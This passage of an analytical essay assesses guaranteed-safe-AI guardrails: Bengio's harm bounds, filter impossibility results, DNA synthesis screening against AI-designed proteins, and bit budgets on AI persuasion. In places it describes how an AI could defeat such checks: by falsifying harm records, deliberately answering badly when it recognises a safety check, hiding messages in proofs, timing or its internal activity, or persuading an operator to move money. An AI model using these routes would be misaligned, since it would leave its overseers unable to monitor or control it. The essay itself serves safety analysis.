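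The conditions do not depend on the agent's abilities, as with the limit on the Lorenz system. If the list contains the true theory and somebody can compute the weights, even a brilliant agent has at most a probability δ of ever finding an action whose risk the guardrail underestimates. This supports the claim that a weaker system can bound a stronger one, at least when weaker means worse at planning. But writing a list that contains the true theory of everything relevant may require more knowledge than any agent has.

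The guarantee also limits only the risk of each action, not the total risk. As the paper points out, an agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has about a 93% chance of causing harm.

### A mechanism on nobody's list

Suppose an inspection rules out the cracked blade, so the limit falls to 1%. But restarting the turbine will also overload an old power line that none of the theories includes, and the real risk of an accident is 60%. Further inspections of the turbine would only reinforce the guardrail's low estimate. The true theory, which includes the line, has a prior of zero, so the bound doesn't apply to the real risk. An agent that knew about the line could cause the accident without the guardrail blocking it.

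The paper's appendix shows that the weights can fail to settle when the true theory is not among those considered. In its example, a coin is fair, but one theory gives heads a probability of, say, 60% and the other gives it 40%. As the tosses accumulate, the weights swing back and forth forever, and each theory at times comes arbitrarily close to certainty, though both are wrong.

Adding a catch-all theory, on which anything might happen, doesn't solve the problem. If the theory assigns a high risk to every action, the guardrail will refuse everything while the theory stays on the list. If it assigns a low risk, it offers no protection. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on the bound, asks whether anyone can enforce conditions like these without assuming what the guarantee should establish.

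Caution can help with some hidden mechanisms if somebody has thought of them. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when the records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories predict the same data, so evidence can't favour either. If an AI system falsifies the records, the data will start to favour the wrong theory. But a guardrail with a low enough cut-off keeps both theories until then, so it can refuse the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

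### Caution over very many theories

The bound shows when each side of a 2024 exchange is right. A critic asked how a guardrail that is cautious over a million theories could allow anything, and Skalse replied that people can be nearly certain of a partial hypothesis even when every complete theory is improbable.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 programs contains a dangerous flaw, and the guardrail has 1,000 equally plausible theories about which one it is. For every program, some theory predicts certain harm, so the cautious guardrail refuses all 1,000 even though 999 are safe, as the critic objects. Averaged over the theories, each program's risk is only 0.1%, so a guardrail that uses the average with a limit of 1% would allow any of them. But it would also let the agent run one program after another. Each harmless run raises the risk of the remaining programs, but that risk doesn't pass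 1% until only 99 are left. An agent that keeps going until the guardrail stops it therefore has about a 90% chance of triggering the flaw.

Suppose that each program runs in a sealed compartment, as on the DARPA helicopter, and harm means disturbing the flight. The 1,000 theories still differ on where the flaw is, but under all of them it can't affect the flight. The highest estimate is therefore low, and the guardrail can allow every program. This is Skalse's partial hypothesis, and it works because somebody has built the system so that the flight is safe wherever the flaw is.

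A long list of theories also requires a lower cut-off. With a million theories and equal priors, a 95% guarantee requires an α below one in 20 million. In Bengio's wider research plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), priors fall exponentially with the length of a theory's description. If a prior halves with each bit, a theory that takes 100 bits to state, about a dozen characters of text, has a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and the cut-off has to be even lower.

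Evidence can quickly eliminate theories that predicted past events wrongly, but it can't eliminate a theory that is right about the past and wrong only about an action nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues recognise that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help.

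They also leave open how to derive bounds from partial explanations, which are needed because a complete theory of the evidence will usually be too large to calculate with. Their theorems apply only to complete theories, so Skalse's reply describes a kind of guardrail that the theorems don't yet cover, though engineers have built the equivalent by hand for pipes and aircraft.

### The exploding bandit

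Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten levers. Each lever has ten visible features, each present or absent, and a hidden rule determines which features add to the reward. A lever's average reward is the number of those features it has, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game. The levers with the highest average rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

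Each of the 1,024 possible rules is a theory, and all of them start with the same weight. The agent plays for up to 25 turns, and the guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a set limit. The results cover 10,000 games for each guardrail.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true rule | Almost no explosions with a strict limit, many with a limit of 10% |
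| Uses the average over theories | No explosions with a strict limit, frequent ones with looser limits |
| General bound, α close to 0 | Refused almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward |
| General bound, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes worse on both reward and explosions |
| General bound, α close to 1 | Rarely refused anything, so explosions were frequent |
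| Bound for independent data | About as cautious as the general bound with a low α |

Each theory's prior is 1/1,024, so the general theorem guarantees that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. A 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001. The values of α that allowed a reasonable amount of play were probably well above 0.001.

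With larger values of α, the bound held more often than the theorem required. But for levers whose true chance of exploding was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger, and the bound held often overall because of the less dangerous levers. A guardrail that is right about most actions may therefore still underestimate the danger of the riskier ones.

In the experiment, the agent chooses levers using the same weights over theories as the guardrail, so the experiment doesn't test a weak guardrail against a strong agent. The list of theories also contains the true rule by construction, and a computer can easily work through all 1,024 of them. For realistic problems, the paper proposes training a neural network to estimate the weights and search for cautious theories. It leaves open how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in that network, a problem learned simulators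 already have.

### Bengio's condition for a guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio's research plan for "Scientist AI", requires a guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", so that the guarded AI can't easily get round it. Scientist AI estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. One of its uses is to check the actions of other AI systems.

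In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing Scientist AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares the system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports his view that an effective safeguard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors.

Bengio's condition can be reconciled with the view of Skalse, his co-author on guaranteed safe AI, that a world model doesn't need to predict as well as the AI system. They have different guardrails in mind. Skalse's examples limit one kind of harm in a domain that somebody has modelled. Bengio wants a learned system to judge any action an agent might propose, including actions whose effects depend on biology, software or people's reactions. Such a guardrail can't rely on a measured physical limit, such as the size of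 a pipe, and the agent could get past it by using anything it understands better than the guardrail does. Bengio's condition is therefore reasonable for general guardrails, but it isn't evidence against a narrow bound.

The 2024 critic agreed that an equally smart system without goals would make a good monitor, and thought that anyone who had one would have little to fear from a scheming AI. But the critic doubted that a world model could be kept distinct from an agent in practice, because reasoning well about the world may require pursuing goals, such as deciding what to think about next.

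LawZero's main argument in 2026 addresses that doubt. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to train the system without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, that such predictors are rare, and that nothing in the training favours them. Their theorem has the form

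probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*,

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, and *C* is the factor by which training might increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Those numbers are only an illustration. The paper argues that both quantities should be small, but the argument rests on assumptions about training that somebody would still have to check.

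The theorem concerns hidden goals in the predictor, so it gives little support to weak guardrails. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions and errors caused by too little data or computing power, which are the most likely reasons for a guardrail weaker than its agent to fail. They also leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, which is the problem of the unlisted power line.

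Fortune (2026) nevertheless reports that Bengio's optimism about a technical solution rose "by a big margin" over the previous year. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes the guardrail as only a first step. He ultimately wants to build a capable agent from the predictor itself by asking it a different question at each stage. Such an agent would get its knowledge from the same model that checks it, so the guardrail would match the agent almost by design. *AI Safety (2026)* places Scientist AI within a larger system that also has independent verification and operational controls. These other parts could provide coarse limits that don't depend on the predictor's intelligence.

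### Harmful requests that a fast filter can't recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason to doubt weak guardrails in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a filter that reads requests before they reach a language model that nobody fully trusts. Engineers can query the model while training the filter but can't see inside the model. The filter must run significantly faster than the model, since otherwise it might cost as much to run as the model does.

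They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there can be a model and a source of harmful requests such that the model obeys the harmful requests, but no such filter can tell them from the innocent ones. Recovering the hidden request takes more computation than the filter can do, but the model can do it. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that are quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have plausible candidates for these puzzles but haven't proved that any are secure.

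Even a filter with more time can fail if the model and a malicious user share a secret. Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite requests instead of refusing them. These also fail if somebody can watermark text in a way that survives the rewriting.

The theorem shows that some models defeat every fast filter, not that any model in use does. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but warn that attacks that once looked contrived have worked in practice. In 2016, thieves used such an attack to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network.

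The theorem requires the filter to accept innocent requests with high probability, so it doesn't apply to a filter that may refuse whatever it can't analyse. But if such a filter can't tell innocent requests from harmful ones with hidden instructions, it must refuse both at practically the same rate. Suppose it receives 1,000 innocent requests and 10 harmful ones. To stop nine of the harmful ones on average, it has to refuse about 900 of the innocent ones.

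Designers can use a weaker gatekeeper if they restrict either the requests a model receives or what it can do after reading them. The theorem applies only when innocent requests vary widely, because that variety leaves room to hide something. A form offering 20 fixed requests leaves almost no room, but it also excludes every other request. Alternatively, a gatekeeper can let the model read anything and limit what the model can do afterwards. The helicopter's kernel, for example, limited what code in the Linux compartment could do without being able to tell whether that code was malicious.

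Another theorem in the paper, about filters that check the model's answers, holds even when the filter runs longer than the model. In that theorem, which answers are harmful depends on a rule in the world that neither the model nor the filter can work out. The theorem shows that some harms could be impossible to recognise efficiently, but it doesn't show that collisions or overflowing tanks are among them. It also doesn't apply where every permitted output is safe, as with the limited push on the Lorenz system.

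Ball and colleagues apply their results to Scientist AI and reach a dilemma. A guardrail weaker than the agent can't reliably block harmful requests. But they ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the guardrail is equally capable and costs about as much to run. LawZero has a fair short-term answer, which is that companies are building agents anyway and somebody has to check them. In the long term, Bengio largely accepts the point by planning to build the agent from the predictor.

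### What a competent agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings, whether or not anyone designed it to. The theorem measures a goal's difficulty by its depth *n*, the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence. The agent doesn't have to be optimal, and *f* is its largest shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate.

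The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. If it is competent, its first action reveals which goal is more likely to succeed. Enough of these choices pin down the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *f*))).

Suppose *f* is 10% and *P* is one half. If the agent can handle goals of depth 51, the error is at most about 0.105. At depth 5,001 it is at most about 0.0105, so cutting the error bound to a tenth takes about a hundred times the depth.

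The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent observes it fully and can reach any state from any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity (2026)* covers the case where the agent sees only part of its environment. The theorem supports Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that dangerous planning requires a predictable world, because an agent can't be reliably good at long tasks in an environment it hasn't learned to predict.

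The result from Richens and colleagues doesn't imply that a certifier needs such a model, because a gatekeeper that only refuses actions isn't pursuing long chains of goals. They also prove that an agent which aims only at immediate results can be optimal without encoding anything about the probabilities. The water tank's gatekeeper, for example, refuses requests longer than 16 minutes and 40 seconds. Anyone who studied its refusals could work out that it assumes an inflow of 3 units a minute, but not that the true inflow is 1.

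A gatekeeper needs a more accurate model if it must allow actions close to the safety limit, such as filling the tank for 40 minutes. But that model only has to cover overflow, even if the AI system's own model covers much more.

### Extracting a certifier from the agent

Richens and colleagues suggest that their method could also help with safety. People may be unable to build an accurate model of a complex domain, but they could extract one from an agent that already works well there. The extracted model would improve as the agent did, so the certifier would keep up automatically and satisfy Bengio's condition.

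So far, the method has been tested on an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agent learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. This is encouraging because real agents also perform unevenly across goals. But a realistic world has far too many states to question an agent about each one.

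Rare events are a more basic difficulty for certification. With goals of depth 51 and an *f* of 10%, the error for an event with a probability of one in 1,000 can be as large as 0.0067, more than six times the probability itself. An extracted model could therefore assign the event a probability of zero and still satisfy the theorem's error bound. An agent can be very good at its tasks without knowing about the rare disasters that the certifier most needs to know about.

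The method also assumes that the agent is trying to achieve the goals it receives. An agent that recognised the questions as part of a safety check could choose badly on purpose, and the extracted model would be wrong wherever the agent wanted it to be. Even an honest agent can reveal only what it has learned, and only about states the questioner has thought to describe. If neither of them knows about the old power line, the extracted model won't include it.

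## Viruses, drugs and DNA orders: coarse rules for biological harm

Nobody can list every way in which a new compound or virus might injure a person, so supporters of guaranteed safe AI have proposed checks that need less knowledge, though checks that predict less also tend to forbid more useful work. Skalse suggested modelling what a drug does inside the body. Ammann would check only whether a virus can get into human cells, and Omohundro would let machines make only DNA that people have already approved.

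Companies that sell custom-made DNA already use a different check, a list of forbidden sequences. Researchers tested it against AI-designed proteins in 2025.

### A model of the human body

Skalse's "narrow but deep" model of the human body would show whether a compound is harmful to ingest. An AI system that designs medicines may also know a lot about law, software and human weakness, but that knowledge doesn't change what a compound does to someone who swallows it.

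Even within that domain, the model must predict how the gut absorbs the compound, what the liver turns it into, which organs the products reach, and how all this varies between patients. Skalse conceded that no such model exists, and that even if one did, nobody could yet compute with it at a useful scale. He thought AI tools might plausibly change this before long.

As with the tank, the precision the model needs depends on the margin of safety. Suppose a drug becomes harmful when its level in the blood passes 40 units, and the normal dose produces a level of 10 in the average patient. If the modellers can show that no patient's level exceeds three times the average, the upper bound is 30 and the gatekeeper approves the drug. If they can show only that no patient's level exceeds five times the average, the bound is 50 and the gatekeeper refuses the drug, even if it is safe for everybody.

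Many cancer drugs work by poisoning cells, so they would fail at any level of precision. To allow them, the specification would have to weigh harm against benefit, and the model would then also have to predict the course of the disease.

The specification also covers only one person swallowing one compound, so it would permit an antibiotic that is safe for the patient but promotes bacterial resistance, or a drug that harms fish when it reaches a river.

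### Viruses that cannot enter human cells

Dickson doesn't expect anyone to build provably safe DNA synthesis machines, because he thinks nobody can predict a new virus's effects without simulating the whole body. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that only an exact forecast, such as how many times a particular person will cough, would need that simulation. Showing that a virus can't get into a human cell is enough to guarantee that it won't infect anybody.

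Under Ammann's rule, modellers pair every protein that the virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair in a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no viral protein can get the virus into a cell, the virus counts as harmless to people. The cell membrane is a bottleneck, like the pipe into the tank, because a virus has to enter a cell before it can infect anyone. The modellers can therefore leave out the lungs, the immune system and the symptoms.

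The rule would allow some advanced work. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an August 2026 study in which researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria and might lead to new treatments. Such a virus would satisfy the rule, however unusual its genome, if modellers could show that it cannot enter human cells.

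But the rule forbids every virus that can enter human cells, even harmless ones. Ammann grants that this includes some helpful gene therapies, which often use a disabled virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Some vaccines work in a similar way, so the rule would forbid them too.

Even this narrow question requires very accurate predictions. Suppose a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 on their surfaces, which makes 30,000 pairs. If the model wrongly predicts entry for one harmless pair in 10,000, and the errors are independent, a harmless virus has about a 95% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Making the model less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it could then miss real cases of entry, which a sound model must never do. Entry can also depend on several molecules acting together, so modellers would have to consider combinations as well as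 pairs.

Ammann's reply therefore works in principle. But Dickson is still right that nobody has the model the rule needs, and at the membrane that model may have to be as accurate as any AI system that designs viral proteins.

Ammann also sketches a larger defence that would apply the same test to the individual pieces of DNA that laboratories make. The test alone would flag many useful drugs, since these also bind to proteins on human cells. Scientists would therefore look for an antibody that neutralises each flagged protein, and machines would block production of the protein only if no such antibody were possible. Hospitals could produce the antibodies on demand, and a monitoring system would search environmental samples for the flagged sequences.

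This resembles the aircraft designs that let a complex controller do anything the backup can still correct. But an antibody in a database is a less dependable backup than a pull-up manoeuvre, because somebody has to notice the outbreak, make enough of the antibody and get it to patients in time. Ammann says the plan is too hard for present capabilities in various ways.

The entry rule also covers only viruses that infect people, so it would miss toxins, which can kill without infecting anyone, and viruses that infect only wheat or cattle. Hindustan Times notes that a serious outbreak in crops or livestock could ruin farmers, disrupt food supplies and halt exports. Modellers could write a similar rule for each important crop and farm animal, but not for every species in an ecosystem.

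### A list of approved sequences

A DNA synthesis machine builds a molecule to match a sequence of letters in a computer file. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro complains that today's machines let anybody make anything. He and Tegmark want a gatekeeper between AI systems and these machines. It would allow only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. He stresses that they never proposed an automatic way to work out which sequences are safe.

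The gatekeeper compares one string of letters with others and makes no predictions about biology. An AI system that knows far more biology than the board still can't make an unlisted sequence match. All the biological knowledge went into the board's decisions, which it could make slowly, using laboratory tests and years of experience as well as models. This is one of the best available examples of how a very simple checker can restrain a very capable AI system.

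The drawback is that the machine rejects everything new. A protein is a chain of amino acids. These come in 20 common kinds, so a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, and any list covers almost none of them. An AI system that designs proteins is valuable largely because it proposes sequences that nobody has made before. If it suggests 1,000 versions of an enzyme and the board spends two hours on each, the review takes about a year of one person's work.

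The board could save time by approving whole families, such as every close variant of an enzyme used in washing powder. But it would then need a model of what proteins do, to know that every member is safe, including the odd ones an AI system might choose.

### Testing a forbidden list against AI designs

Most DNA suppliers instead allow everything except sequences that look dangerous. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 US screening framework defined a sequence as of concern if its best match was a sequence from a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had an identical one.

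Such a screener uses resemblance as a proxy for harm. This works well as long as dangerous sequences come from nature. But a protein's effects depend largely on its shape, and AI design tools can generate very different sequences that may fold into a similar shape.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to redesign one toxin. They submitted the redesigned versions to four DNA synthesis companies, and nearly all of the versions passed screening, according to The Tech (2025).

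Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) then ran a much larger test, reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. In this computer-based test, they used open-source AI software to create variants of known proteins of concern and checked whether screening tools flagged them. According to heise online's *Study*, the test covered over 75,000 variants and four commercial screening systems.

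The tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. They missed thousands of variants, according to Microsoft's summary of the study (2025). The researchers and the tools' makers then developed an update, and in a second trial the tools caught 97% of the sequences that seemed most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication. These results don't show how much the tools improved, because the first figure covers the whole set of variants and the second covers only part of it.

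They also don't show how many working toxins or viral proteins would get past a supplier. The team ranked the designs by computer predictions of whether they would keep their function, and noted that nobody knew how the proteins would actually behave. The missed 3% might therefore contain many working proteins or none.

A later laboratory study tried the whole process on harmless proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as reassuring. The study suggested that the AI tools tested may not be able to change a protein's sequence enough to evade an updated screener while keeping the protein working. This evidence is indirect, since dangerous proteins might behave differently, but testing those would mean making them.

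The 2026 paper also put the four screening tools through a harder test. Two of them did well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved on the originals. But the test included only designs that at least three of the four tools had flagged in the earlier study, so it can't show whether the tools would now catch the designs that most of them had missed.

Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge that existing screeners will be ineffective if AI tools learn to design working proteins with minimal similarity to natural ones. They think present design tools are largely incapable of this, so their confidence in screening rests partly on the limits of those tools. This is the situation the 2024 critic described, in which the checker has to improve whenever the AI system does.

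### Screening for what a protein does

The obvious remedy is to look for dangerous functions instead of familiar sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a May 2026 proposal, argues that this is feasible. The number of possible proteins is immense, but those that do anything must satisfy physical and chemical constraints that a model could learn. The proposal suggests starting with toxins, the easiest targets, then moving to the more complex functions of pathogens.

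Such a screener would need to predict function roughly as well as the design tool does, though only for harmful functions. It would also be a learned model, so an AI system that optimised its designs to pass would tend to find the screener's errors, just as policies trained in learned simulators tend to find the simulators' errors. Wittmann and colleagues report that work on such tools is at an early stage and none is ready for use.

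American officials have found the change difficult too. The government's screening standard was due to move from resemblance to function on 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

Rules based on function have limits too. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that people could in theory build many harmful constructs without using any sequence from a pathogen. In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) argues that rules about listed organisms and sequences are a poor fit for artificial cells, which range from simple mixtures of chemicals to systems with their own genomes. She therefore wants officials to consider a system's properties, intended use and setting. That requires a broader model of the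 world than any list of sequences.

### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and send orders to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and try to defeat the screeners. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the government previously relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

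The policy also extends gatekeeping to the laboratory, where a new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This is close to the arrangement Omohundro wants, except that the screener authorises anything not on a forbidden list. Officials could later switch some machines to a permitted list by changing only the screener's rule.

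Screeners will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. This gives DNA screening an advantage over software checking, where an author whose code is refused can quietly rewrite it and try again. Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) calls for compulsory screening and record-keeping, and argues that records matter because a single sequence may raise no concern on its own.

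The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't bind privately funded buyers or the suppliers that serve only them. Gammack, who heads a synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays some orders, so a provider that skips it may win the customer. A Senate bill, described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers.

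Customers could also order DNA from abroad. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign companies that want to sell in America may adopt its rules. She also examines similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

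In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raises a different problem, which a better model of proteins would not solve. The policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

The two kinds of list differ most when somebody orders a sequence that nobody has seen before.

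| What happens | Forbidden list | Permitted list |
|---|---|---|
| Someone orders a new, harmful sequence | Allowed unless it resembles a listed one | Refused |
| Someone orders a new, harmless sequence | Usually allowed | Refused until the board approves it |
| The board misjudges a harmful sequence as safe | Allowed, because it is missing from the list | Allowed, because it is on the list |
| Sequences that are safe alone become dangerous together | Allowed unless the screener compares orders | Allowed unless the board has considered the combination |
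| Someone uses a machine without the check | No protection | No protection |

The people who write a forbidden list have to think of each danger before the designer does, and a capable AI system can search an enormous range of sequences for one they missed. If the list instead names what is permitted, the system can search only for mistakes among the approved items, dangerous combinations of them, or a way around the machine.

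A list of 10,000 approved sequences contains about 50 million pairs, far more than a board could test, so an AI system that understands biology better than the board might still find a dangerous pair that the board missed. The board can reduce this risk by keeping the list short or by limiting which sequences one customer may order, but both measures exclude more legitimate research.

Regulators could also combine the lists of permitted and forbidden sequences. Suppose a supplier receives 1,000 orders, of which 900 are for permitted sequences and 5 match forbidden ones. Specialists would need to review only the other 95, so the permitted list would barely affect most laboratories. But this would save little work for an AI system that designs new proteins, because nearly all its orders would need review. Specialists would have to judge what each protein does, and for unfamiliar designs they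 would need a kind of model that nobody has built yet.

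## Human persuasion: limiting a channel that cannot be modelled

An approved list can work for DNA because a synthesis machine only makes molecules. Much of what AI systems produce is text, and its effects depend on what people do after reading it, so a world model that certifies such a system has to include people.

Dalrymple and colleagues would model people nondeterministically, allowing a range of behaviours without predicting which will occur, because they think an accurate and readable model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. This approach requires no theory of psychology, but it is useful only if none of the allowed behaviours can do much harm.

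### A clerk with two passwords

Suppose an AI system proposes payments for a company, and a clerk has to approve each one. The specification is that the company must not lose more than £10,000 in a month. Nobody can predict which payments the clerk will approve, so the model allows for every possibility, including that the clerk approves them all. The payments come from an account that starts each month empty and receives only £10,000 a month, so the specification holds whatever the clerk approves.

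The clerk also has the password to the company's main account, which holds £5 million. The modellers left the password out because they assumed an honest clerk would never empty that account. That assumption is reasonable while nobody is trying to change the clerk's mind. But if the AI system may also write to the clerk, the model has to allow for a message that persuades the clerk to transfer the money.

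But the model then includes the transfer as a possible response to every message. "Good morning" and a skilful fraud both get a bound of £5 million, because a set of possible behaviours doesn't show which message makes which behaviour more likely. The gatekeeper has to refuse both, so the bound is useless. To permit the greeting, the modellers would need to know what a greeting can and can't make a clerk do, which is the psychology they had hoped to avoid.

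The company could instead take the password away, or ask the bank to cap transfers at £10,000 a month. Either would restore the bound without a model of human psychology, much as the pipe's capacity did for the tank. But someone at the bank can lift the cap, and the AI system might persuade that person too, perhaps through the clerk.

Another way to avoid predicting people is to forbid the AI system from giving advice it believes is harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody can interpret its inner workings.

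### Leaving the AI system one bit

According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one danger Guaranteed Safe AI should contain is an AI system exploiting human psychology. One commenter, who had done part of a PhD on generating programs automatically, strongly expected the method to fail at this. They asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting it.

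Ammann's essay describes two tools that could help, although they are meant to defend against hidden messages in solutions that pass the gatekeeper's checks. One is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. For example, if people ask for the prime factors of 8,051, smallest first, the only correct answer is 83 and 97, so the AI system can't vary it to send a message. The system can only answer or decline, and that choice conveys at most one bit of information. The same is true of an answer a million digits long, because the question determines every digit.

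Few practical questions have only one right answer. A request for a bridge design, for example, has many acceptable answers. People could make the answer unique by asking for the cheapest acceptable design, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The proof would then have to rule out every cheaper design, which may be much harder than proving that one bridge will stand.

The proof can also carry a message, because most facts have many proofs and the AI system chooses which to give. A small program could check the proof and delete it before anyone sees it. But advocates of guaranteed safe AI want people to be able to audit the proofs, and an auditor would be reading something the AI system wrote.

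Where a proof of uniqueness is too difficult, Ammann would limit the entropy of the AI system's choice among answers. Entropy measures in bits how unpredictable a choice is, so a choice among 1,024 equally likely answers has an entropy of 10 bits. But entropy is an average, so a limit on it can still allow an occasional long message. Suppose an AI system gives the standard answer 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise chooses among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely long texts. The entropy of its choice is only about one bit, yet one time in 1,000 it can send a 1,000-bit message. Limiting the number of possible answers would prevent this.

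### A budget for each reader

Another commenter used the one-bit rule to answer the challenge about psychology. The overapproximation would model people with a single number, *N*, and assume that they are safe from any attack of fewer than *N* bits, whatever its content. If each use of the AI system conveys at most one bit, people may use it up to about *N* times and must then stop.

The commenter recognised that nobody knows a safe value for *N*, and suggested using the first few bits to find ways to raise it. The right value probably also depends on time, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than 1,000 in a year. The budget covers only information, but an AI system might affect people's minds through drugs or disease, so engineers would need separate checks on its physical effects. If people use several AI systems, each can have its own budget only if somebody proves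 that the systems can't coordinate.

Side channels could let an AI system exceed the budget. For example, it might vary how quickly it answers or how much energy it uses. If a reader can distinguish 1,000 delays, the timing of each answer can convey about 10 extra bits. The gatekeeper can prevent this by releasing all answers at a fixed hour, though people then have to wait. Researchers who study the system's internal activity open another channel, because the system could arrange that activity to spell out a message. Some of the monitoring that safety researchers want would therefore use up the budget.

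Limiting how much information an AI system can send also doesn't limit how much harm it can do. If a company has decided to move £5 million whenever the system answers yes, a single bit can trigger the transfer. A proof of correctness prevents a false yes, but the system can still withhold an answer when doing so would cause the most harm. The people who ask the question must therefore make sure that getting no answer is safe.

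### The arithmetic of a fixed list

The idea of restricting what an AI system can say predates guaranteed safe AI. Stuart Armstrong has written about low-bandwidth oracles, AI systems that only answer questions and whose answers carry very little information. Dalrymple and colleagues cite earlier work by Armstrong and others on confining AI systems, and their own design is compatible with any method of confinement.

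A simple calculation shows how such a restriction can protect people without a model of the reader. Suppose people write a list of messages in advance, and each message has at most one chance in a billion of being harmful. The AI system then sends whichever message it likes. Even if it can recognise a harmful message perfectly, it can do harm only if the list contains one. If the system has *b* bits of choice, the list has 2^*b* messages, and

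P(harm) ≤ 2^*b* × 10⁻⁹.

| Messages on the list | Bits of choice | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1,024 | 10 | about 1 in a million |
| about 1 million | 20 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| about 1.07 billion | 30 | 1, which says nothing |

The calculation holds however capable the AI system is. But each extra bit doubles the limit, and at 30 bits there is no guarantee left. At that size, if the messages are independent and each has exactly a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful, the list has about a 66% chance of containing at least one harmful message.

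A conversation uses up the allowance quickly. Three messages, each chosen from a list of 1,024, can form 2³⁰ sequences, or just over a billion. If a sequence can persuade someone when no single message would, and each sequence has a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful, the guarantee disappears with the third message.

The guarantee also fails if the AI system writes the list. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to messages whose authors were not trying to cause harm, whereas an AI system could make every message harmful. Even a list of two would then give no protection. Choosing between two messages conveys only one bit, but the system also chose the words in them. With a vocabulary of 2,048 words, each word can carry 11 bits, so a 50-word message can carry 550 bits.

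The figure is hard to justify even for a list that people wrote. To be 95% confident of it from testing alone, testers would have to send about three billion messages without causing any harm. The tests would also have to cover the situations in which the AI system might use each message. Telling a railway worker "The line is clear" is harmless unless a train is coming, and the system can choose to send that message when one is.

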